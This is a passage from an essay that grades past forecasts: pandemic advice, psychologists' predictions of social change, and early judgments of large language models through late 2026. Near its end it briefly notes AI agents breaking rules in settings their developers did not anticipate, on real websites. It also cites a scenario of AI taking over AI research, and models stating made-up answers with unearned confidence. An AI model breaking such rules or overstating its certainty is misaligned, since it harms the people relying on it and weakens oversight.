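| Surfaces are an important route. | Weakened | Wash your hands and disinfect surfaces. | Handwashing is still worthwhile, partly because it prevents other diseases. Routine deep cleaning against COVID-19 is not. |
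| There is no evidence that masks could help the public. | Failed as stated | Healthy people do not need masks. | Health agencies reversed it within months, but people still dispute mask rules. |

The advice to keep a distance held up because it works whether the virus travels in droplets or in aerosols, which become more dilute as they spread. Jimenez and colleagues give an ancient example of a measure that worked even though the theory behind it was wrong. The Romans drained swamps because they thought the air there carried disease, and this reduced malaria by removing the mosquitoes' breeding grounds.

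The mistaken belief about how the virus spread did more harm when people used it to decide which precautions to skip. If the virus spread only through falling droplets, two people six feet apart in a closed room would need neither masks nor an open window. Many American schools put clear plastic screens between desks. These screens can stop droplets, but air still flows around them. Jimenez and colleagues say such screens cost billions of dollars and may even have increased infections.

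## Psychologists' predictions of social change during the pandemic

During the pandemic, reporters asked psychologists how it would change people and society. Psychologists had theories about isolation, stress and the fear of disease, but had mostly tested them on individuals and small groups. Two related projects, both involving the psychologist Igor Grossmann of the University of Waterloo in Canada, compared scientists' judgments about American society with national data.

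### What psychologists told reporters

*On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments* (Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues, 2023) draws on a search of more than 1.8 million online news texts for interviews with academic psychologists published between mid-March and mid-May 2020. The search found 169 articles, in which 213 psychologists made 719 judgments about the effects of the pandemic. Three raters recorded whether each judgment fell within the speaker's field and what reasons the speaker gave.

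The psychologists were speaking outside their own field in 27% of cases and gave no reason in 47%. When they did give a reason, they cited research or theory only 21% of the time and current events 73% of the time, for example pointing to the hoarding of toilet paper as a sign of panic. Reporters might have cut references to research, so the team looked separately at opinion pieces that psychologists had written themselves. In these, psychologists gave reasons more often but cited research no more often.

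The team did not score the 719 judgments. Instead, it asked other scientists for predictions that it could check.

### Forecasts from April and May 2020

In total, 717 scientists took part, about 80% of them psychologists. They answered in early April or around the start of May, and a nationally representative sample of 394 Americans answered in May. Everyone estimated how much various features of American society would rise or fall over the next six months, one year and two years. The researchers found good national data for ten of these features at six months and five at one year.

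| Subject | Scientists right about direction at six months | At one year |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 89% | 9% |
| Political polarization | 73% | No data |
| Trust in other people | 61% | No data |
| Charitable giving | 59% | 38% |
| Violent crime | 54% | 65% |
| Traditional values | 50% | No data |
| Concern about climate change | 42% | No data |
| Individualism | 35% | No data |
| Loneliness | 17% | 21% |
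| Life satisfaction | 13% | No data |
| Birth rate | Not scored | 54% |

On average, the scientists correctly predicted the direction of change 50.5% of the time at six months, about as often as chance, and 35.1% of the time at one year. For the four topics with data at both dates, the simple average fell from 55% to 33%, mostly because of depression. The most likely explanation is that scientists expected depression to stay above its April 2020 level, but it had fallen below that by the following spring.

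Hutcherson and colleagues found no reliable difference in accuracy between scientists and laypeople. Scientists who said they had expertise in a subject did no better on it than other scientists, and professors did no better than graduate students. By contrast, the British experts Recchia and colleagues surveyed in April 2020 clearly beat the public at forecasting deaths and infections.

An average of 50% doesn't rule out some skill among the scientists. On several subjects nearly all of them agreed, and were right or wrong together, so the study's thousands of answers tested their shared view on only ten questions. A group with a 70% chance of being right on each of ten unrelated questions would still get five or fewer right about 15% of the time. However, the scientists showed no advantage over laypeople on the same ten questions.

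The researchers measured change from April or May 2020, when the pandemic had already disrupted most people's lives. A psychologist who thought the pandemic would make people less satisfied could therefore have been right compared with 2019, but wrong about the next six months if satisfaction was already near its lowest point.

Scoring predictions only on direction is harsh when little changes, because a small survey error can make a rise look like a fall. Hutcherson and colleagues reply that psychological theories usually predict the direction of a change rather than its size, and that scoring size led to similar conclusions. Even when most scientists got the direction right, they usually expected too large a change. The team accepts that ten topics are few, but it chose topics on which psychologists had relevant theories and reason to expect a change, so it regards them as close to a best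 case for accurate prediction.

Scientists were less confident than laypeople. In Kara-Yakoubian (2023), *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists’ accuracy in predicting societal change*, Grossmann says this suggests they may have been more aware of their limitations. Participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale rather than giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate how well calibrated they were.

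### Asked what had already changed

A forecast can fail because of events nobody could have expected. To test this explanation, the team ran another survey in late October and early November 2020, asking 270 scientists and 411 laypeople how much the same subjects had changed since the end of April. By then, participants had lived through any surprises from those six months. If surprises had been the main problem, the scientists should have done much better.

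When judging changes that had already happened, the scientists were right about the direction 51.9% of the time. This was slightly better than the forecasts, but laypeople had improved by at least as much. The scientists also went wrong on the same subjects as before. Where most forecasters had been wrong, an even larger share of people were wrong in hindsight, and their estimates were more extreme.

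Most of the relevant national data did not exist yet or had not been published, so participants had to rely on other information. Scientists said they had used news reports for 45% of their judgments and vivid personal experiences for 30%, and laypeople gave almost the same figures. People who relied on news reports tended to be less accurate and those who relied on personal experience more accurate, though neither source helped much overall. A psychologist in Chicago may know that her students are struggling and read that people elsewhere are too, but to tell whether the national average has risen or fallen since April, she needs a survey that asked similar people the same question then and now.

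Without such data, people can't check their own forecasts either. A psychologist who predicted in April that life satisfaction would fall, and believed in October that it had, would have counted the forecast as a success. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the experts*, Grossmann recalls a researcher telling a major conference that their theory had "predicted everything in the pandemic".

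The later survey may be better evidence about press commentary than the forecasts are, because only 28% of the 719 judgments in the news were predictions. The other 72% were about effects that psychologists thought were already happening.

The psychologist Matt Grawitch argues in *Why Expert Predictions So Often Fail* that forecasting is the wrong test of expertise, because experts are most useful when they diagnose a present problem and can ask questions and gather evidence. The scientists in the later survey were judging the recent past, but they had little evidence and did barely better than the forecasters. This fits Grawitch's view that experts need evidence, but it also means that a question about the present can be as hard for them as one about the future.

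Hutcherson and colleagues use the same survey to answer another objection, that officials may have listened to psychologists' warnings and prevented the predicted harm. If so, they argue, people looking back should have reported smaller changes than the forecasters expected, especially in depression and well-being, but respondents reported larger ones. This reply is only partly convincing, because respondents were so often wrong about what had happened that their reports are not good evidence of whether a policy worked.

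In March 2021 the team asked 203 Americans how accurately ten groups would predict the pandemic's effects on matters such as loneliness and violence. Respondents rated psychological scientists above most of the other groups, including economists and political scientists, and rated politicians below the average American.

### Two forecasting tournaments

The participants in these surveys had no data to work from and probably relied mostly on intuition, so their results may understate how well social scientists can predict. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023), a large group of researchers that Grossmann founded, reports on two tournaments that supplied past data. Teams could forecast up to twelve monthly measures for the United States, covering life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings on Twitter, support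 for each main party, political polarization, and racial and gender bias.

In the spring tournament, 86 teams received data from January 2017 to March 2020 and made forecasts for the 12 months from May 2020. In the fall tournament, 120 teams received data up to September 2020 and made forecasts for the six months from November.

Because the measures use different units, the organizers calculated a scaled error:

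scaled error = average error of the forecast ÷ average month-to-month change in the past data.

If support for a party had typically moved by one percentage point a month and a team's forecasts were wrong by three points on average, its scaled error would be 3. In the spring tournament, the average scaled error ranged from 1.04 for openly stated stereotypes about gender and careers to 5.92 for implicit bias against African Americans, which researchers infer from how quickly people sort words and faces. The standard is severe because it compares errors in forecasts made up to a year ahead during a pandemic with monthly changes in calmer times. The Forecasting Collaborative acknowledges that scores above 1 are not surprising.

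Simple statistical forecasts made from the same data are a fairer comparison. The organizers used three: the past average, a straight-line trend, and a "random walk", which starts from the latest figure and adds changes like those seen in the past. The teams beat all three methods on only one of the twelve measures in the spring and on five in the fall. Even in the fall, the straight-line trend had about half the teams' error on polarization.

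Beating all three simple methods is hard, partly because nobody knows in advance which will do best. The teams beat the average of the three on three measures in the spring and seven in the fall. In the fall, the simple methods' errors were about 43% larger than the teams' overall. That difference is large enough to matter to someone using the forecasts, though the Forecasting Collaborative calls it small. The conclusion that social scientists did no better than simple statistics therefore fits the spring tournament better than the fall one.

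The organizers also asked 802 members of the American public to make forecasts from the spring data. Overall, the scientists were not reliably more accurate than these laypeople. They did better on four measures, but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction. The main test scored each layperson's forecasts separately, although the study describes it as a comparison with the wisdom of the crowd. Averaging forecasts usually reduces their error, so a pooled public forecast might have been harder to beat.

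Critics could say that the tournaments attracted weak forecasters or gave them too little reason to try. The organizers reply that many participants were established scholars, and that they announced winners and rankings, though they paid no prizes. However, around 80% of participants reported no forecasting experience, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change*.

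The data had weaknesses too. Software estimated life satisfaction from the language of tweets, and the figures on bias came from volunteers who visited a website. But poor data can't be the main reason for the errors. Support for the Republican Party was among the hardest measures to forecast, even though those figures came from reputable national polls, and gender bias was among the easiest.

It may also be unfair to judge theories developed in ordinary times by how well they predict a once-in-a-century crisis. The organizers answer that they chose subjects for which researchers already had theories about the effects of disease or isolation. They accept that social scientists might do better in normal times.

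### What went with better forecasts

About 40% of the forecasts in each tournament used only intuition or theory. In the spring, these forecasts were not reliably better than the public's, but forecasts that used past data were. Among teams that used statistics, simpler models tended to do better than complicated ones. Teams that combined several disciplines did somewhat better. Teams chose their own methods, so these patterns don't prove that the methods made the forecasts more accurate. Better forecasters may have been more likely to use the data.

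More recent data also seem to have helped. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average scaled error for the same six months fell from 2.54 in their spring forecasts to 1.99 in their fall ones. But teams that revised their spring forecasts after seeing their earlier errors did no better than teams that joined in the fall, so the newer data probably helped more than the chance to learn from mistakes.

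The tournament and survey results seem to differ on whether expertise improved forecasts. *The limits of expert judgment* (Grossmann, Hutcherson and Varnum, 2023) says that teams forecast better in subjects they specialized in, and gives depression as an example. Depression is a poor example because it was not one of the tournaments' twelve measures. The surveys did include it, and they showed no overall benefit from expertise.

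The two projects defined an expert differently. In the surveys, scientists reported whether they had expertise or training in a subject. In the tournaments, teams were more accurate if a member had published research on the subject. Tournament teams also rated their own expertise, but those ratings did not predict accuracy, which is consistent with the survey results.

The tasks differed as well. A specialist who sees three years of monthly figures may know which changes are noise, but that knowledge is of little use to someone with no figures and a few minutes to answer. The tournaments also measured the size of each error, so they could detect small improvements that would not show up in a test of direction alone. The improvement was small, with forecasters' publications on the subject explaining only about 0.7% of the variation in accuracy.

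*When expert predictions fail* (2024), a later review of such research, finds "no conclusive evidence" that specialist expertise improves predictions of societal change. That fairly describes the results of these two projects. Specialists may have a slight advantage when they have good data, but the surveys provide no evidence that they have one without it.

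## Early judgments of large language models

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. OpenAI's GPT-2 showed in 2019 that such a program could write a passable paragraph, and ChatGPT made the technology famous in November 2022. By then linguists, computer scientists and professional forecasters had begun to say what these programs were and how capable they would become. Some made numerical predictions, as the social scientists in Grossmann's tournaments had to, and those are the easiest to check. The verdicts below date from early December 2026, and several may change.

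### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these fields, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025.

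Four of those questions were about benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
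| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts' forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84, only a little better.

Better language models were behind all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, but those figures would measure how surprised each group should have been only if the results were unrelated.

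Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may be partly due to a general optimism about technology.

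Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Those who did well on the short-term questions did not share a particular view of the long-term risks, so the results can't show whose fears about AI deserve more trust.

### The MATH forecasts of 2021

Earlier forecasts had also underestimated progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark, paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict how well AI systems would do on it. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of the problems. The forecasters predicted 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and just over 50% by 2025, which struck Steinhardt as remarkably fast. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the actual figure for June 2022 was 50.3%.

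Google published the winning result on the day of the deadline. If it had waited until July, the record at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too high. A single date is a poor test of a forecast when results can jump like this, but the forecasters were still wrong about how soon such a jump could come.

Hypermind's forecasters had some excuses. The software limited how wide a range they could give on some questions. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group that worked without that limit and had a good record on AI. It gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% even by 2026.

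The results on the other three 2021 questions were less dramatic. Progress on MMLU was also much faster than predicted (about 68% against a forecast of 57.1%), and progress in recognizing actions in videos was somewhat faster. But systems improved more slowly than expected at classifying images altered to fool them, which was the only one of the four questions about reliability under attack.

Forecasts improved after the initial surprise. Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) shows that the results fell near the middle of his ranges for both MATH and MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had been slower to adjust. In their first round they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would pass 55% by 2024, apparently because many had missed the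 news that the score had just reached 50%.

### Forecasts scored in 2026

By 2025 some forecasters were no longer underestimating how fast AI benchmark scores would rise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of that year. Most worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than the average expert did.

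| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (extremely hard math problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

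Their benchmark forecasts were good, with some too high and others too low. They did worse on effects outside the laboratory, underestimating revenue by about half and expecting roughly three times as much public concern as there was.

Other groups remained too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and the public. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

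The writer Benjamin Todd belongs to that panel and has graded his own forecasts and other people's. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher score than most panelists expected. It had scored 94% by September. Todd (2026) concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. He suggests that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given good forecasts.

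Some detailed forecasts have predicted faster progress than has occurred. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, which they revised to about 75% in July. The revised figure means the scenario runs about a third too fast, a much smaller error than that of forecasts that are decades too slow.

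People also disagreed about how soon AI would match human forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the statistician Nate Silver said in 2025 that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best of them, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. Cowen's estimate looks much closer. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, withdrew that judgment a year later (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). On December 1, 2026, Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual AI.

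### The Riemann hypothesis

Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. OpenAI's AI solved one, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

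On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's Claude model. Days earlier, the central estimate on Metaculus for a solution had been 2035, and in October the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a forecast in which Claude itself gave such an effort a 0.05% chance of working within 40 days.

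Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Within a day, independent mathematicians had used several checking programs to confirm that the steps were valid.

Some forecasts are formally still open. In 2025 the institute's panel asked whether AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median of about 20%. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says so, which it can't do until two years after the solution is published in a suitable outlet. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who gave 40%, thought this rule might explain the low figures (the Forecasting Research Institute's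 *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*), but it can't explain an estimate of 2054.

The proof may have led some people to expect too much. Within a week, traders on one prediction market raised from 5% to more than 50% the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks AI is advancing very fast, considered this an overreaction.

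### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

The most famous early judgments of language models were arguments in prose, which are harder to score than numerical forecasts. OpenAI made one of the first when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It published only a small version of the model, citing "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity, but OpenAI had been fairly modest, calling its decision an experiment and saying it was not sure it was right.

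OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay might have prevented some misuse, so this doesn't show that the caution was foolish, but GPT-2 was probably too weak to help a propagandist much. Two recent Brown University graduates had built and published a similar model in August, so the delay could not have held back a determined group for long.

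The announcement was more accurate as a warning about later models. OpenAI has since closed accounts that propagandists and scammers were using. However, it wrote in 2022 that it had expected disinformation but had found a much wider range of abuse, including spam for dubious medical products.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a bolder judgment of GPT-2 that same month. He guessed that it would fail to add 4,008 and 2,006, since it could hardly count past five. He also guessed that a very similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power would detect the pattern and learn simple arithmetic. Häggström calls the essay "extraordinarily insightful". GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly and four-digit numbers about a quarter of the time. Alexander gave no date, but he was right about the mechanism, and he had reasoned from what GPT-2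 had learned without being taught.

### "Stochastic parrots"

The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in March 2021. They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language it has seen, based on how likely they are to occur together but "without any reference to meaning". They argued that people find meaning in the result because people always assume a mind is behind fluent language.

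In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," Bender and her colleagues expected language models to do well on tests of understanding. They said this would show only that a system can pass such tests by manipulating the form of language. Higher benchmark scores therefore don't refute their argument. The phrase "stochastic parrots" later became a slogan for the simpler view that language models can only repeat what they have read.

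A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain in those terms, because nobody had written one for a model to copy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this point in the title of a post, "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis", which *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) includes in a digest of reactions. Researchers have also found signs of planning inside language models. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that one of its models chose a rhyming word before writing the line that led to it.

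A defender can reply that none of this shows that a model connects words to the world. That part of the judgment remains contested because philosophers still disagree about what meaning requires. The definition also described systems that learned only by predicting text, while companies now also train models by rewarding correct answers. As with the Carnegie Mellon study of lonely internet users, the definition may have fitted its subject reasonably well in 2021 and then gone out of date.

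The practical warnings have held up better. Bender and her colleagues said that models trained on the internet would absorb its prejudices. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. The warning that readers would trust fluent nonsense also came true. In 2023, for example, two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

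"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" raised a concern about energy use that has a mixed record. It cited an estimate that one especially wasteful way of developing a model emitted 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide. Google researchers later found that this estimate was 88 times too high. But the industry has grown so much that its total electricity use is now a serious political issue.

Bender has not retreated. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines".

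### Gary Marcus and the wall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in *Nautilus*. Deep learning, the method behind language models, adjusts a large network of simple units to fit examples. Marcus opened with an optimistic prediction that had failed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outdo them, but hospitals still needed radiologists when Marcus wrote.

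Marcus mainly disputed the belief that developers could fix the remaining problems by making models bigger. Larger models predicted text better, but he pointed out that this was an observed pattern and not a law of nature, and that accuracy at predicting text did not measure comprehension. He wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", and noted that truthfulness and common sense were improving little as models grew. He recommended combining deep learning with symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules.

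Marcus's claim that AI was hitting a wall quickly failed as a prediction about what AI would be able to do. Less than four months after his essay appeared, the score on the MATH benchmark had risen from 7% to 50%. Marcus was also badly wrong about mathematics later. Todd reports that Marcus called a 2025 forecast of the coming progress "pure fantasy".

The complaint about truthfulness has held up better. Although models have become more capable, the leading ones still guess at answers, sometimes in very confident language. Claude gave the Riemann effort a 0.05% chance and called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Mowshowitz judged its confidence "entirely unearned".

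Marcus's recommendation is the hardest part to score. Today's systems write and run code, and the most impressive mathematical results depend on Lean, which follows explicit rules. Marcus can fairly call that a hybrid, but his opponents can reply that a neural network came up with the proofs and Lean only checked them. Bigger models were also just one source of later progress. Todd lists three others: rewarding models for correct answers, giving them longer to reason, and letting them use tools. Anyone who said in 2022 that size alone would not be enough can claim to have been right, though Marcus's headline suggested much more.

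Marcus's replies have shifted. When OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, he wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026) that they might be a step toward general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean "with no generality whatsoever". Six weeks later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026), he called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that AI could not have found it without months of expert guidance. That may be true of the Riemann hypothesis, but Torres cites a *Quanta* report that most of OpenAI's October results had come from a single prompt.

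### Noam Chomsky on explanation

The linguist Noam Chomsky, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, argued in "The False Promise of ChatGPT" (*New York Times*, March 2023) that intelligence consists of explaining things, which requires knowing what could not be the case as well as what is. A child works out the grammar of a language from very little evidence, whereas ChatGPT finds statistical patterns in a vast amount of text and, they thought, would learn a language impossible for humans as easily as a real one. They concluded that the predictions of such systems "will always be superficial and dubious".

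Some of the essay's claims were easy to test. The essay suggested that a model might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people. Readers soon reported that ChatGPT understood the sentence correctly. Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about impossible languages by training small models on English and on scrambled versions of it that no human community could speak. The models learned English more efficiently. Later work with other languages found a less clear difference, so the evidence weakens the claim but does not refute it.

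Chomsky and his co-authors were wrong to say "always". Proving a theorem means showing that it could not be otherwise, which they had said these systems could not do. They could answer that explaining something means making a person understand it. Alpöge published no readable account of his proof, and he said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that figure was a joke and the real one is about 60,000. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight, and that AI's proofs have not.

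This objection seems to be at least partly about how people have presented the proof so far. Alpöge described several of Claude's ideas that astonished him, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to spend years drawing out the rest. If they find a short and illuminating argument in the proof, the objection will be much weaker.

Chomsky's argument about children was stronger. A child hears perhaps tens of millions of words while learning to speak, and a leading language model trains on trillions, so the model's success is weak evidence about how people learn. Chomsky repeated his criticisms in interviews that spring, but a stroke in June 2023 largely ended his public work, so nobody knows what he would say about the recent proofs.

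### Microsoft's "sparks"

Two weeks after Chomsky's essay, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had spent months trying an early version of GPT-4 on problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and drawing, and thought it could "reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of artificial general intelligence. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, which developed GPT-4. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because that version was never released to the public.

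The claim about breadth has held up, since later models improved in all of those fields at once. The label is harder to judge because people disagree about what AGI is. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a demanding definition, under which a system must do better than 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at a reasonable cost. In spring 2026, the median expert who assumed that AGI would arrive this century expected it in 2050. GPT-4 was far from AGI under that definition, but a system that far away could still be called an "early" and "incomplete" version of it.

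The paper's account of the model's weaknesses has held up best. Bubeck's team reported that GPT-4 made things up and could not plan ahead. It was right only 58% of the time when asked to answer sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 at once. When the researchers had it write out each step, it got every sum right, even with somewhat larger numbers. They suggested that models might need a slower kind of thinking in addition to quick word prediction. In September 2024, OpenAI released a model trained to reason at length before answering, and most of the later success in mathematics came from such models.

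Bubeck joined OpenAI the following month and has since published work on how its models help scientists. He has sometimes been more enthusiastic than the evidence justified. In October 2025 he had to explain that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in old papers to some supposedly open problems, rather than solving them itself. Within a year, AI was solving open problems.

### The elections of 2024

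More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, the first year in which anyone could cheaply produce convincing fake speech and pictures. That January, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation, including AI-generated material, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The forum warned that false information could undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments and lead to unrest.

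Two weeks later, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The call showed that the means to deceive voters with AI existed, but the expected surge in such deception did not happen. Meta said that AI accounted for less than 1% of the false content that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around the major elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive. They added that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

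The experts correctly judged what the technology could produce, but they assumed that more and better fakes would deceive more people. Propagandists already had plenty of fake material but lacked an audience willing to believe it. Companies and governments had also prepared for the threat, which may have prevented some of the harm.

The forum's experts ranked the risk first again in January 2025. They may still be right about persuasion, a smaller part of the original warning. In experiments that *Nature* published in December 2025, talking to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale, more than political advertisements usually do. But the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, and a campaign would have to find voters willing to do the same.

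### Which way the errors ran

The table separates the parts of these judgments and names what could change each verdict.

| Judgment | Standing in December 2026 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| People will misuse language models to deceive (OpenAI, 2019). | Survived for later models, not for GPT-2 | Little |
| Withholding GPT-2 was wise (OpenAI, 2019). | Cannot be scored | Nothing likely |
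| Models have no access to meaning (Bender and colleagues, 2021). | Contested | Better knowledge of how models work inside |
| Models absorb prejudice, and people trust them too readily (Bender and colleagues, 2021). | Survived | Better training |
| Deep learning is near its limits (Marcus, 2022). | Failed | A long halt would revive only a weaker version |
| Larger models will not become truthful through size alone (Marcus, 2022). | Survived so far | Capable models that reliably admit ignorance |
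| Such systems cannot explain, and their predictions will always be superficial (Chomsky and co-authors, 2023). | Failed for mathematical results, contested for explanation | A readable version of the Riemann proof |
| GPT-4 was an early form of AGI (Bubeck and colleagues, 2023). | Cannot yet be scored | An agreed definition |
| AI-made disinformation will disrupt elections (World Economic Forum, 2024). | Failed for 2024 | Wide use of persuasive chatbots |

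Skeptics, superforecasters and most AI researchers underestimated how capable the models would become. Some forecasts, such as AI 2027 and those for SWE-bench Verified, were too high, but by fairly small margins. The tendency to underestimate may not hold for other capability forecasts, because these all cover the same few years of unusually fast progress, and because researchers tend to ask about tests that current systems fail, where scores have more room to rise than to fall.

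Optimists made more of the mistakes about reliability. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, tracks twelve bold predictions and had settled five by August. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site chooses the most prominent claims, so its 20% isn't a general success rate, but the results suggest that optimists overestimated reliability. An employer needs an AI to be right nearly every time, which is harder than getting a problem right once to win a medal.

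Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) found the same contrast when it scored ten forecasts made that January. By August, AI was well ahead of expectations in mathematics, but no AI was close to planning a 100-guest wedding on its own, which the blog attributed to poor reliability and judgment. AI agents still break rules in settings their developers did not anticipate, sometimes on real websites.

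That gap may be closing, at least in software. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey in April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a skilled person an hour and a half. Less than three weeks later, the new Anthropic model had doubled that. The gap may take longer to close in other kinds of work, such as planning a wedding, that can't be tested along the way as code can. But many skeptical claims about reliability could turn out to be wrong, as Clifford Stoll's remark about online payments did, because companies can make a great deal of money by making AI more reliable.

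Forecasters overestimated how much AI would disrupt elections and concern the public, and greatly underestimated revenue from AI. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and he judges that they were right. Extending that forecast by even two years would be risky, because the same people expected AI to take much longer to reach its current abilities.

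## Which traits went with judgments that held up

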